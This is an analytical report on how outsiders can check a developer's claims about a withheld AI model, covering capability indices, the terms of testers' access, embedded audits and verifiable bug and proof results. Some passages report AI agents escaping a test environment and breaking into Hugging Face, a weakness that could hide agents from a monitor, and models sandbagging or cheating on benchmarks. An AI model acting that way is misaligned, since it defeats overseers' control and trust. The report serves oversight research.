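METR has since started using longer tasks. Its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers public models, so it is unlikely to settle how far ahead Mythos Preview was in April. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models did worse on tasks that require judgement than on coding. For instance, METR asked the models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs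 useful.

One direct comparison used a task longer than most of METR's. Before the April announcement, an outside partner that Anthropic does not name gave an early version of Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem with five key insights to rediscover. The early version found four, and Opus 4.6 found two. The partner estimated that finding those four would take an experienced engineer several days to a week. This is a single, unusually easy-to-check task, but the result suggests a gap between the models on work that METR's suite barely covers.

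### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Time horizons cover a narrow range of work. The ECI combines many benchmarks, so it can cover more. It also allows comparisons over long periods, because harder benchmarks take over when the best models get nearly full marks on the easier ones.

Epoch AI fits a logistic curve to each benchmark, which gives the score to expect from a model of a given capability. In outline,

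expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how steeply scores rise. The method estimates capabilities and difficulties together from a large table of results. The table can have many gaps, since a model's scores on a few benchmarks are enough to place it on the scale, though with more uncertainty.

Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a hard one 160, both with a = 0.2. A model with a capability of 150 should score 88% on the easy benchmark and 12% on the hard one. A model with a capability of 155 should score 95% and 27%. The same five-point difference in capability produces a gain of 7 percentage points on the easy benchmark and 15 on the hard one, so comparing raw percentages from different tests can't show which of two improvements is larger.

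Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. These models work through a problem at length before they answer. The rate for models without this ability is 6 points a year. Epoch AI also finds that progress sped up by 90% around April 2024, so a critic and a defender of Mythos Preview can reach different conclusions by choosing different baselines.

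At the faster rate, two months add 2.3 points to the index. That is less than the uncertainty about a single model, since the 90% interval for o3 runs from 145.3 to 148.5. The index can therefore show a trend over a year or two, but it can't reliably show whether one model arrived a few weeks early.

If the only scores for a withheld model are the developer's own, any flaws in them carry over into the index. Combining many tests evens out random errors, but it doesn't remove an advantage the model had on every test, such as a better harness or a larger token budget. In the example above, a harness that raised the first model's score on the hard benchmark from 12% to 20% would add three points to its capability, more than the trend adds in two months. Selective reporting and flawed tests like those in SWE-bench would also distort the index.

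### Anthropic's evidence that the trend bent

Anthropic made its own version of the index, the Anthropic ECI or AECI. It covers about 300 models, most of them from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Only a few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so Anthropic warns against comparing AECI scores with Epoch's. It published the scores as a chart without a table. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* calls the chart "pretty but hard to read" and therefore had to extract the values from the image.

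Anthropic plotted the capability of its successive best models over time and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. The later line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep as the earlier one, depending on which of the three preceding models Anthropic used as the breakpoint, so by this measure its progress had sped up.

The range is wide partly because the later line is based on so few models. If the breakpoint is the model just before Mythos Preview, the line connects only two models released a few months apart. On a scale like Epoch's, a two-point error in the score difference over two months changes the slope by 12 points a year, nearly as much as the normal trend. Mythos Preview's score is also especially uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it.

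Anthropic tested the result by removing groups of benchmarks and models, and by refitting the index at each past release date to see whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears. It reports that the slope ratio was relatively stable when it removed data, but that the size of the bend varied significantly with the data and method. It worries most about the choice of benchmarks, since another reasonable selection could make the model look stronger or weaker.

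Anthropic's line includes only its own models, which is a further problem with comparing this result to the industry's trend. If the company had been behind its competitors, it could have sped up sharply just by catching up. The first five models in Epoch's series of record-holders since September 2024 came from OpenAI and Google.

### The dispute over the trend

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a blog post, gives the strongest reading of Anthropic's chart. It projects a 50% time horizon of 87 hours for Mythos Preview, which is 2.9 doublings from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, or a little over eight months' progress at METR's fastest rate. The post supports this with Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview passed two of three thresholds that Anthropic equates with 40 hours of expert work. But Opus 4.6 also passed one of those two, the threshold for the kernel task, when it used the experimental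 harness.

On the day of the announcement, Donahue (2026) forecast a much shorter horizon of 16 hours in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* He had compared combined benchmark scores with METR's horizons for 14 reasoning models and applied the relationship to Mythos Preview. Both forecasts relied on Anthropic's self-reported scores, yet they differ by a factor of five. The upper end of METR's interval in May was 55 hours, which counts against the 87-hour forecast, but METR doesn't consider its task suite reliable at such lengths. METR's lower bound of 16 hours can't confirm Donahue's figure either.

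Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies' claims, has argued that Mythos Preview is not far off the existing trend. METR's result gives his view some support because it is consistent with that trend. The UK institute's cyber tests also give it some support. According to the blog post *How good is Mythos?*, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are clearly tied on those tests, which suggests a general advance across the industry.

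The best reply to Marcus is the cybersecurity index that Epoch AI built in June from about fifteen benchmarks. On that index, Mythos Preview is about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 is two or three months ahead. Even the low end of the interval for Mythos Preview is ahead of the trend, though the benchmarks mostly measure how well a model can turn known flaws into attacks. Epoch tested Mythos Preview before the announcement, according to Anthropic, but doesn't appear to have published a general ECI score for it.

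Marcus and Epoch can both be right, because a model may be far ahead in one skill and close to the trend in general. Marcus's argument also weakens Anthropic's main claim less than it may seem to. At the pace METR has measured since 2024, a model exactly on trend would have a time horizon 60% longer than one from two months earlier, which many people would call substantial.

Such a gain may not fully carry over to ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and METR has found that models do worse on messier ones. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations from METR's chart and the ECI greatly overstate the length of research task that models can complete in practice. He relies on data from OpenAI and Google about how their own staff use AI. He notes that Anthropic has not released data of the same detail and quality,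 so outsiders can't make the same check for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

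## What outside testers are allowed to see and publish

Outside testers need the developer's permission to use a withheld model, and the terms of that permission affect what they find. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models' abilities in biology, had four business days with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. OpenAI had agreed to five, and SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations, testers often need at least 20 business days.

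Even a four-day test can show that a model is able to do a particular task, but it is weaker evidence about whether the model is more capable than its predecessor, which testers have usually been able to study for months.

### How each term affects the measured gap

A short test usually makes the gap between a new model and its predecessor look too small. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that testers with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods, build a harness for the model or rerun failed tests. Suppose an older model solves 50% of a set of tasks with a harness that the testers have refined over months. The new model would solve 70% with an equally good harness but solves only 55% with the one they can build in four days, so they will report a gap of 5 points instead of 20.

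Safety filters on the new model also shrink the measured gap between it and its predecessor, because a blocked request counts as a failure. This matters most for hacking and biology. But developers sometimes give testers a "helpful-only" version of a new model, which hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. If testers compare that version with the filtered public version of the predecessor, the gap will look too large. For a fair comparison, the developer has to remove the safeguards from both, so testers depend on the developer even for the public model.

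Testers who can read a model's reasoning, the text it writes while working towards an answer, can correct errors that make a new model look weaker or stronger than it is. They can better tell whether the model failed because it lacked the ability or because it refused. They may also notice that it recognised the test and held back, which would make it look weaker. Cheating makes a new model look stronger if it cheats more than its predecessor, as Cursor's tests of Claude models on SWE-bench Pro suggested.

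Testers who have access to the weights, or permission to train the model further, can bring out abilities that prompting alone misses. The extra training tends to raise a model's score, so if only the new model gets it, the measured gap between the two models will be too large. Access to the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens mainly reduces noise, because testers can calculate how likely the model was to give the right answer instead of estimating it from many attempts.

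Knowing the developer's own results helps testers notice mistakes, but it can also pull their estimate towards the developer's. If the developer reports a gap of 25 points between the two models and the testers measure 10, they will probably look for faults in how they ran the new model, but they may not look as hard if they measure 25 straight away. When the developer's figure is too high, this uneven checking pushes the testers' figure up too. Testers can reduce the problem by recording their results before they see the developer's.

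Payment gives testers a reason to find what the payer wants. A company benefits from a large gap between the new model and its predecessor when it advertises a leap in capability, and from a small gap in dangerous skills when it wants to show that the new model is safe to release.

A right to block publication can make the published gap too large even if every test is honest. Suppose the new model is really 10 points better and many groups measure the gap, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 6 points. If the developer blocks every result below 10, the average published gap will be

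10 + 6 × √(2/π) ≈ 14.8 points.

Readers would overestimate the improvement by almost half, though nobody had tampered with a test.

### Three levels of access

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues group the possible terms of access into three levels, each of which includes everything in the one before it. They had tests of dangerous capabilities in mind, but the same terms matter when testers compare two models.

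| Level | What testers can do with the model | What the developer tells them | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query several versions, read the reasoning, switch filters on and off | Basic facts about the model and brief statements about internal test results | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Train it on their own data, see token probabilities, change how it selects tokens | Detailed test methods and the settings used to run the model | At least 20 business days |
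| AL3 | Inspect and change its internal states, train it towards objectives they define | Full test reports and transcripts, the design of the harness, details of the training data | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, and AL2 for models with significant jumps in capability. AL3 might suit a step change in capability, especially if the release decision depends on the results. By that standard, a model whose developer reports "a striking leap" in benchmark scores should get at least AL2.

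To check a claim that one model is more capable than another, testers need the developer's information as much as they need the model. At AL1, they can measure the gap but may be unable to explain any difference from the developer's result. At AL2, the developer discloses methods and settings, which could show whether it gave both models the same token budget. At AL3, testers could use transcripts to check whether Mythos Preview looked up answers to SWE-bench Pro problems.

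In January 2026, practice often fell short even of AL1. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues found that outside testers could usually query a model and read its output, sometimes including its reasoning, but couldn't examine its internals. Testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. No developer appeared to have given outside testers more than 20 business days, and none of these testers had yet tested a closed model with full access to its internals. These findings rest on public information, so private arrangements may have given some testers more time or access.

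Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside testers still often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. But a tester who starts earlier, such as 20 business days before the release, may measure a different checkpoint from the one the developer announces, because the developer may keep changing the model.

### Testing a model and verifying a claim

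A tester can find that a new model is much better without confirming the developer's figures. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluation, which measures or analyses the properties of a system or company, from verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true. The UK institute evaluated Mythos Preview by running it on simulated networks. To verify Anthropic's score of 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro, someone would have to examine the runs behind it.

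Brundage works at AVERI, one of the testers in Google's double-blind pilot. He and his colleagues propose audits of claims about safety and security, but auditors could use many of the same methods to check claims about capability. The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far readers can trust an audit's conclusions.

| Level | Typical length | Main basis for the conclusions | What auditors may still miss | Estimated cost |
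|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Tests of one system and the company's statements | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Mostly direct evidence from sampled systems and records | Sophisticated fraud, problems outside the sample | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Access to all models and records, continuous monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
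| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 may matter most for claims that compare two models. At AAL-1, auditors might trust a company's statement that it tested both models the same way. At AAL-2, they would rerun a sample of the company's tests to check that it ran them as described, and they could detect whether it had reported only the favourable results. They would also compare the models' statistical signatures to confirm that they had examined the model in use. This could resolve some of the confusion over Mythos Preview's checkpoints.

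Brundage and colleagues regarded AAL-1 as the best that existed when they wrote. They considered one of the first examples to be METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models. They thought AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026, but that AAL-3 and AAL-4 needed further research and might not be possible until 2027 or later. The cost estimates are very uncertain.

They found that public reporting on outside tests was sparse. Contracts were usually confidential, and some system cards didn't name the testers. Anthropic likewise didn't name the partner that gave Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem, so readers can't ask the partner how long it had the model or whether Anthropic could have blocked the result.

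### Testers inside the company

In September 2026, Charnock, Williams and colleagues argued in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that outside testers should have more access. In an embedded assessment, testers usually work in the developer's offices and have much the same access as employees to its internal systems, staff and documents. Bank supervisors and nuclear regulators already use similar arrangements. Embedded assessments are especially relevant to withheld models, because a model that a company uses only internally may not undergo the tests that a public release would have triggered.

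METR did the first such assessment in March. One staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to bypass part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. METR found several previously unknown weaknesses. One of them could hide an agent's activity from the monitor if a single software setting was changed. METR considered this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

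In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators couldn't query the model involved. They also had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Both assessments examined how well a company controlled its agents, and neither compared a new model with its predecessor. Charnock and colleagues' September paper also focuses on monitoring, security and whether models behave as intended. But embedded testers would be well placed to check a claim that one model is more capable than another. They could use internal records to find out which checkpoint produced a score and what tools it had. They could also interview staff to learn whether the company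 had put as much effort into testing the old model as the new one.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded evaluators ongoing access to his company, with desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, then promised evaluators employee-like access at his company.

The same month, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. The team has six researchers, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report.

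On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, for a first phase of embedded evaluations. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners. He thought the agreements might well satisfy the promise OpenAI made at the White House, but not Altman's earlier, stronger pledge of employee-level access.

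### Who decides what the public sees

Access to a company's records doesn't help the public much if the company can suppress the findings. Anthropic gives different evaluators different levels of access and publishing rights, according to UA.News. Evaluators that do narrow reviews, such as SecureBio, need the company's permission to publish. A middle group receives more information and can publish without approval. METR has the most access, and Anthropic has given up the right to block its reports.

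Anthropic can still ask METR to remove some information, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of a model's architecture. METR may tell readers what kind of information it removed and whether it agreed with the decision. Removing these three kinds of information would not prevent METR from reporting how much better one model scored than another. Amodei's September proposal also allowed Anthropic to remove commercially sensitive information. A company could use that exception to hide token budgets or harness details, which readers need to judge whether a comparison was fair.

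In the report on the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood could describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other information that wasn't public. By contrast, four companies gave METR confidential information for its *Frontier Risk Report* without requiring approval of the text, though METR still removed some supporting context without marking each omission.

Charnock, Williams and colleagues want embedded testers to publish detailed reports at least every three months and to state whether any redaction affects their conclusions. For reluctant companies, they also discuss a compromise, an exit clause that lets the developer block publication of the findings but not disclosure that the assessment took place. The published results would still be biased, but readers would know how many reports were missing. Readers who knew of ten comparisons but could read only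 four would have reason to distrust the average of those four.

A developer can also influence the published record by choosing when to invite testers. Charnock, Williams and colleagues warn that companies may be more willing to commission one-off assessments when they expect favourable findings. A fixed schedule or a permanent testing team reduces this problem.

### Whether companies act on the findings

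The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) examined 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. Casper, Singh and colleagues identified 179 findings in these reports that met their criteria for significant risk. They found no specific and proportionate public response from the company to 154 of those findings (86%). A response counted only if it was a concrete measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, that the company publicly attributed to the finding.

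This doesn't prove that companies ignored 86% of the findings, because they may have fixed problems without announcing it or without crediting the tester. Anthropic acted quickly on some of the serious weaknesses that METR found in March, and Brundage and colleagues mention cases in which developers fixed problems found by the British and American institutes before releasing a model. But if companies don't document their responses, outsiders can't tell whether they fixed a problem. Casper co-wrote both of Charnock's papers, so he already favoured stronger outside scrutiny.

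The findings also had little effect on public policy. The Belfer Center team traced 211 adverse findings to a particular model or developer. Policymakers took up 40 of these in some documented way, but only one case involved binding action.

### Dependence and conflicts of interest

Outsiders often learn about a problem only if the company chooses to disclose it. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, published in *Science*, Holz credits OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta with reporting that their research models had broken into other organisations' systems. He points out that nobody outside the companies could have discovered, reproduced or verified what happened. The same is true of many test results for unreleased models.

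Testers who want to see more have little leverage. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate the terms. He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

Accenture has a more ordinary conflict of interest. Since December 2025, it and Anthropic have run a joint business group that promotes Anthropic's products to other companies. Anthropic also pays Accenture directly for its evaluation, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. When NPR asked both companies about the conflict, Anthropic didn't respond, and Accenture referred to press releases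 that didn't mention it.

Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. That rule doesn't cover a firm that earns money by helping to sell the company's products. If Accenture, for example, reported that a new Claude model was far better than the last, readers would have good reason to look for a second source.

METR's ties to AI companies are less direct. It has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of AI products give it an incentive to keep "a cordial relationship with AI companies". It shares a research centre with some of the companies' employees, and some of its staff have close personal relationships with people who work at them. METR says that it takes no other payment from AI companies or their employees, controls its own research methods, and has introduced a conflict-of-interest policy.

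Some AI safety campaigners think these ties are reason enough to stop investing in outside evaluations. They argue that evaluators who need the companies' goodwill can't be independent, and that the evaluations achieve little unless the law stops companies from releasing dangerous models. They also object that such tests let companies proceed until an outsider demonstrates a danger, when the companies should have to prove that their models are safe.

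Defenders of evaluations reply that lawmakers can more easily require tests once competent testers exist. They also note that financial regulators recruit from the industry they supervise because few other people have the expertise. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, similarly told NPR that qualified people will probably have crossed paths during their careers.

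The argument about the burden of proof is weaker when the claim is that a model is better than its predecessor. If testers fail to find a dangerous ability in four days, the company may treat the result as permission to release the model. But if they fail to find an improvement the company has advertised, the company needs better evidence. Testers still depend on the company for access, so one who reports a disappointingly small improvement may worry about getting to test the next model.

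### What the law requires

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for serious risks. It calls for "appropriate" access and treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but it doesn't define such access in detail. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues devised their access levels partly to fill that gap. NPR describes outside evaluation under the EU's AI Act as a recommendation, not a requirement.

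Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. They must also hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the law. The audit doesn't have to measure a model's capabilities. The clauses that Charnock, Williams and colleagues quote require developers to publish the framework but not the auditor's findings.

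Under the White House accord of September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. The accord is voluntary, and the pledges that NPR describes don't include publishing the results. California's SB 53 requires developers to send a state office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Neither the accord nor the law gives the public a right to see an outside comparison between a withheld model and its predecessor, so publication still depends mainly on what the developer and the tester agree to.

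## Results anyone can check without the model: software bugs and mathematical proofs

Outsiders need a developer's permission to test a withheld model, but they can check some of its results without that permission. If the model finds a flaw in a web browser, the browser's engineers can confirm it. Finding the flaw may take hundreds of attempts, but anyone who has a file that crashes the browser can reproduce the crash by opening it. If the model proves a theorem, mathematicians can check the proof, and sometimes a computer can verify every step.

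A model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody had reported, which Carlini and colleagues gave as a reason for testing Mythos Preview on real software instead of benchmarks. But developers choose which results to publish and rarely disclose the failures or the total cost. A confirmed bug or proof is therefore evidence of an ability, but seldom of how often the model succeeds or whether it is more capable than its predecessor.

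### From a private report to a public identifier

People who find a security flaw normally report it privately, so that the software's maintainers can fix it before attackers learn of it. A flaw that Mythos Preview finds in Anthropic's own searches goes through five stages:

1. Copies of the model search different files of a program. If a copy suspects a flaw, it runs the program to test the idea and writes a report with an input that triggers the fault. Another copy then judges whether the report is real and interesting.
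2. Anthropic sends the most serious reports to security professionals it has hired, who validate them before Anthropic contacts the maintainers.
3. The maintainers reproduce the fault, decide whether it is a security flaw or an ordinary bug, and rate its severity.
4. They write a patch and ship it in a new release.
5. They publish an advisory with a CVE identifier, which is a number in a public catalogue of known security flaws.

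Memory errors are easier to confirm than logic errors. A tool called AddressSanitizer separates real memory errors from false reports almost perfectly. No such tool exists for logic errors, such as a way around a login check, so people have to judge those reports. A CVE identifier shows only that the maintainers accepted the flaw, not how the model found it.

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, few of its findings had got that far. Carlini and colleagues claimed thousands of flaws of high or critical severity, but maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws. The larger number was an extrapolation from 198 reports that the hired professionals had reviewed. They gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and came within one level in 98%. With 198 reports, the standard error of the 89% is only

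√(0.89 × 0.11 / 198) ≈ 0.022,

or 2.2 percentage points. A bigger uncertainty is whether the 198 reports were typical, because Anthropic picks the most serious findings for review.

### What a published hash proves

Anthropic couldn't describe the unpatched flaws without helping attackers, so it published hashes of some of the documents about them. A hash is a fingerprint calculated from a document's contents, and nobody knows a practical way to reconstruct a long document from its hash. Once Anthropic publishes a document, anyone can calculate its hash and compare it with the one published in April.

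The post by Carlini and colleagues lists 15 hashes of reports and demonstration attacks on targets that include web browsers, operating systems and cryptography libraries. In its main announcement, Anthropic promised to reveal the specifics after a fix was in place. Carlini and colleagues set a limit of 90 plus 45 days after Anthropic reports a flaw to the affected party. For a flaw reported on the day of the announcement, that limit ended on 20 August. The post still showed the hashes in mid-July.

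A matching hash proves that Anthropic had this exact file when it published the hash. Anthropic used a 224-bit version of SHA-3, a standard hash function. Finding two files with the same hash would take around 2^112 attempts, far more than any computer can make, so Anthropic can't swap in a different report later. The publication date is less certain because Anthropic can edit its own web page, but a copy that someone else saved at the time would confirm the date.

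Until Anthropic publishes the file, readers can't use the hash to tell what it contains, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the files "could be empty". After publication, readers can see what Anthropic claimed in April, but the maintainers still have to confirm that the flaw is real. The hash also can't show whether Mythos Preview found the flaw, how much help it had or how many attempts failed.

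A developer could also publish hashes of a hundred doubtful reports and later reveal only the ten that turned out to be right. Anthropic guarded against this by promising to release every document on its list, so outsiders can count any that are missing. But the list covers only a tiny part of the thousands of flaws Anthropic claimed to have found, and Anthropic chose which ones to include.

### One flaw in curl

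One of the least flattering accounts by maintainers outside Anthropic is Stenberg (2026), *curl up 2026 summary*. Stenberg founded and still leads the development of curl, a data transfer program that runs on practically every phone and in many cars. The Linux Foundation had offered him access to Mythos Preview, but after weeks of delay he agreed to let someone else run the model on curl's 176,000 lines of code. He received the report on 6 May.

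The report listed five "confirmed" security vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already describes, and the team classed the other as an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty bugs not listed as vulnerabilities, and few of these were false alarms.

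Stenberg concluded that the hype around the model was mainly marketing. Other AI tools, including OpenAI's Codex Security, had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, and probably a dozen or more of their findings were published as security flaws. He saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found more advanced problems than those tools, though he said that it might be a little better and that curl was only one project.

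He also pointed out that the earlier tools had easier bugs to find. This can make a better model look worse. Suppose a program has 100 easy bugs and 100 hard ones. An older model finds 80 of the easy bugs, and the maintainers fix them. A newer model can find 90% of easy bugs and 40% of hard ones, so it finds 18 of the 20 remaining easy bugs and 40 hard ones, or 58 in total. That is fewer than the older model's 80, but the newer model would have found 130 in the original code.

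The curl result is therefore weak evidence about the gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, especially as Stenberg gives no result for Opus 4.6. It is better evidence that outsiders should wait for the maintainers to judge flaws before counting them. A sample of five with one success is too small to give a general rate, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 72%.

The scan probably missed some flaws too. Halfway through the same release cycle, the curl team had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for publication, a record for the project. Stenberg attributes only one to the Mythos Preview scan, and some of the others were probably in the code the scan had searched. He doesn't say how many runs the scan involved, so more runs might have found those flaws.

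### Firefox with both models

A total such as "thousands of flaws" depends heavily on the condition of the software, because any competent searcher will find many flaws in old code that nobody has examined. Comparing how many flaws two models find in the same program removes much of this uncertainty. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has published figures for both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

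The search with Opus 4.6 began as an Anthropic project. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* that the model reported its first flaw after twenty minutes. Three researchers validated it before Anthropic filed a report. By then the model had produced fifty more inputs that crashed the browser, and Mozilla asked Anthropic to send everything in bulk. Anthropic submitted 112 reports. According to Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team*, they led to 22 CVE identifiers, 14 of them for high-severity bugs. The other 90 reports concerned bugs Mozilla did not count as security-sensitive.

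Mozilla then used an early version of Mythos Preview. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* credits the model with finding 271 vulnerabilities that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) lists 180 of them as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low.

| | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview (early version) |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the search | Anthropic | Mozilla |
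| Published effort | Two weeks, nearly 6,000 files | No number of runs or cost |
| Main release with the fixes | Firefox 148 | Firefox 150 |
| Security bugs | 22 | 271 |
| High severity | 14 | 180 |

The newer model's count is about twelve times as high, both in total and for high-severity bugs. The count is strong evidence that Mythos Preview can find serious flaws in well-tested software, because Mozilla ran the model and its engineers had to fix what the model found. But the two searches also differed in several other ways that affect the ratio.

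Mozilla credits its success to better technique as well as better models. After receiving Anthropic's reports in February, it built its own harness and first tried it with Opus 4.6, which found an "impressive amount" of unknown vulnerabilities. Mozilla then added systems to run many searches in parallel, remove duplicates and track each bug until its engineers had fixed it. When Mythos Preview arrived, Mozilla only had to swap the model. Part of the twelvefold difference must come from this preparation, and part may come from a longer or more expensive search.

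The code had also changed. Before running Mythos Preview, Mozilla had fixed most of the bugs Opus 4.6 found, so the newer model had fewer easy bugs left to find. This makes the ratio too low, as in the curl example. New code written between the releases could have added bugs and raised the ratio, though some of the bugs Mozilla describes were 15 or 20 years old.

How bugs are counted matters even more, because Mozilla gave the 22 Opus 4.6 flaws separate CVE identifiers but groups bugs from its internal searches under shared ones. Firefox 150 had three such groups, which covered 316 bugs, including the 271 from Mythos Preview. Counting identifiers would give 22 for Opus 4.6 and at most three for Mythos Preview.

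The count of 22 also leaves out some vulnerabilities that people found with AI help before Mythos Preview. The *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q1* (2026) reports that Mozilla's own team found dozens more after Anthropic's first batch. Including them would lower the ratio considerably, but the newsletter doesn't give an exact number or break it down by model.

Mozilla's figures for April allow a rough comparison between Mythos Preview and other models used with the same system. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs that month. Besides the 271, outsiders reported 41 and Mozilla found another 111. It divides these 111 roughly into thirds: bugs that Mythos Preview found but Mozilla fixed in other releases, bugs that other models found with the same system, and bugs found with older techniques. Mythos Preview therefore found about 308 bugs and all other models about 37, a ratio of about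 eight to one. However, Mozilla doesn't state how much it used each model. If it switched most of its searches to Mythos Preview as soon as it could, the other models had less chance to find bugs.

Mozilla rates a bug as high severity based on the type of crash it causes, and generally doesn't build an attack to check whether the bug can be exploited. One high-severity bug is usually not enough to take over Firefox, because the browser has several layers of defence. The bug count is therefore better evidence of a model's ability to find flaws than of its ability to exploit them.

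Anthropic has published a better-matched comparison on other software. Carlini and colleagues ran each model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points into about a thousand open-source projects. They graded the worst crash from each run on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 produced between 250 and 275 crashes at the two lowest levels and one at level 3. Mythos Preview produced 595 at the two lowest levels, a handful at levels 3 and 4, and ten at level 5.

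Each model got one run per entry point, so extra attempts can't explain that gap. The newer model produced a little more than twice as many crashes at the low levels, far below the twelvefold ratio from Firefox, and its clearest advantage was at the most serious level. But Anthropic ran this test alone and didn't publish the crashes. Outsiders could verify each crash without access to either model if they had the inputs. They would have to rerun Opus 4.6, which is public, to check which crashes it missed.

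### How a computer checks a proof

A computer can check some mathematical proofs. Lean is a programming language in which people or models can write fully formal theorems and proofs. A small core program checks that each step follows from earlier steps and the accepted axioms. An author who leaves a gap must mark it with the placeholder "sorry", which anyone can search for.

In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results from an unreleased version of its Astra model. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes each as solving a long-standing problem or making substantial progress on one. Quartz (2026) reported that the Lean files contained no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. A reader can therefore have a computer check the proofs without trusting OpenAI or understanding the arguments.

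The reader still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem, because small differences can make a theorem much easier to prove. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because that number system has no negatives. A translator who overlooks this may state the wrong theorem. A theorem is also easy to prove if its conditions contradict each other. Lean would accept a proof that every even prime number above 2 is a perfect square, because there are no such primes.

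A correct proof may also have been published already. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found existing papers containing the solutions. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems, had marked them "open" because he didn't know of a solution. Finding the papers was useful, but it was evidence that the model could search the literature, not that it could prove theorems.

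### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from another unreleased model, which it has not named. They form 372 families of related results. A family can contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs, so not every manuscript is a separate discovery. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists, among other claims, a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture (a famous problem in computer science) and progress towards the Riemann hypothesis.

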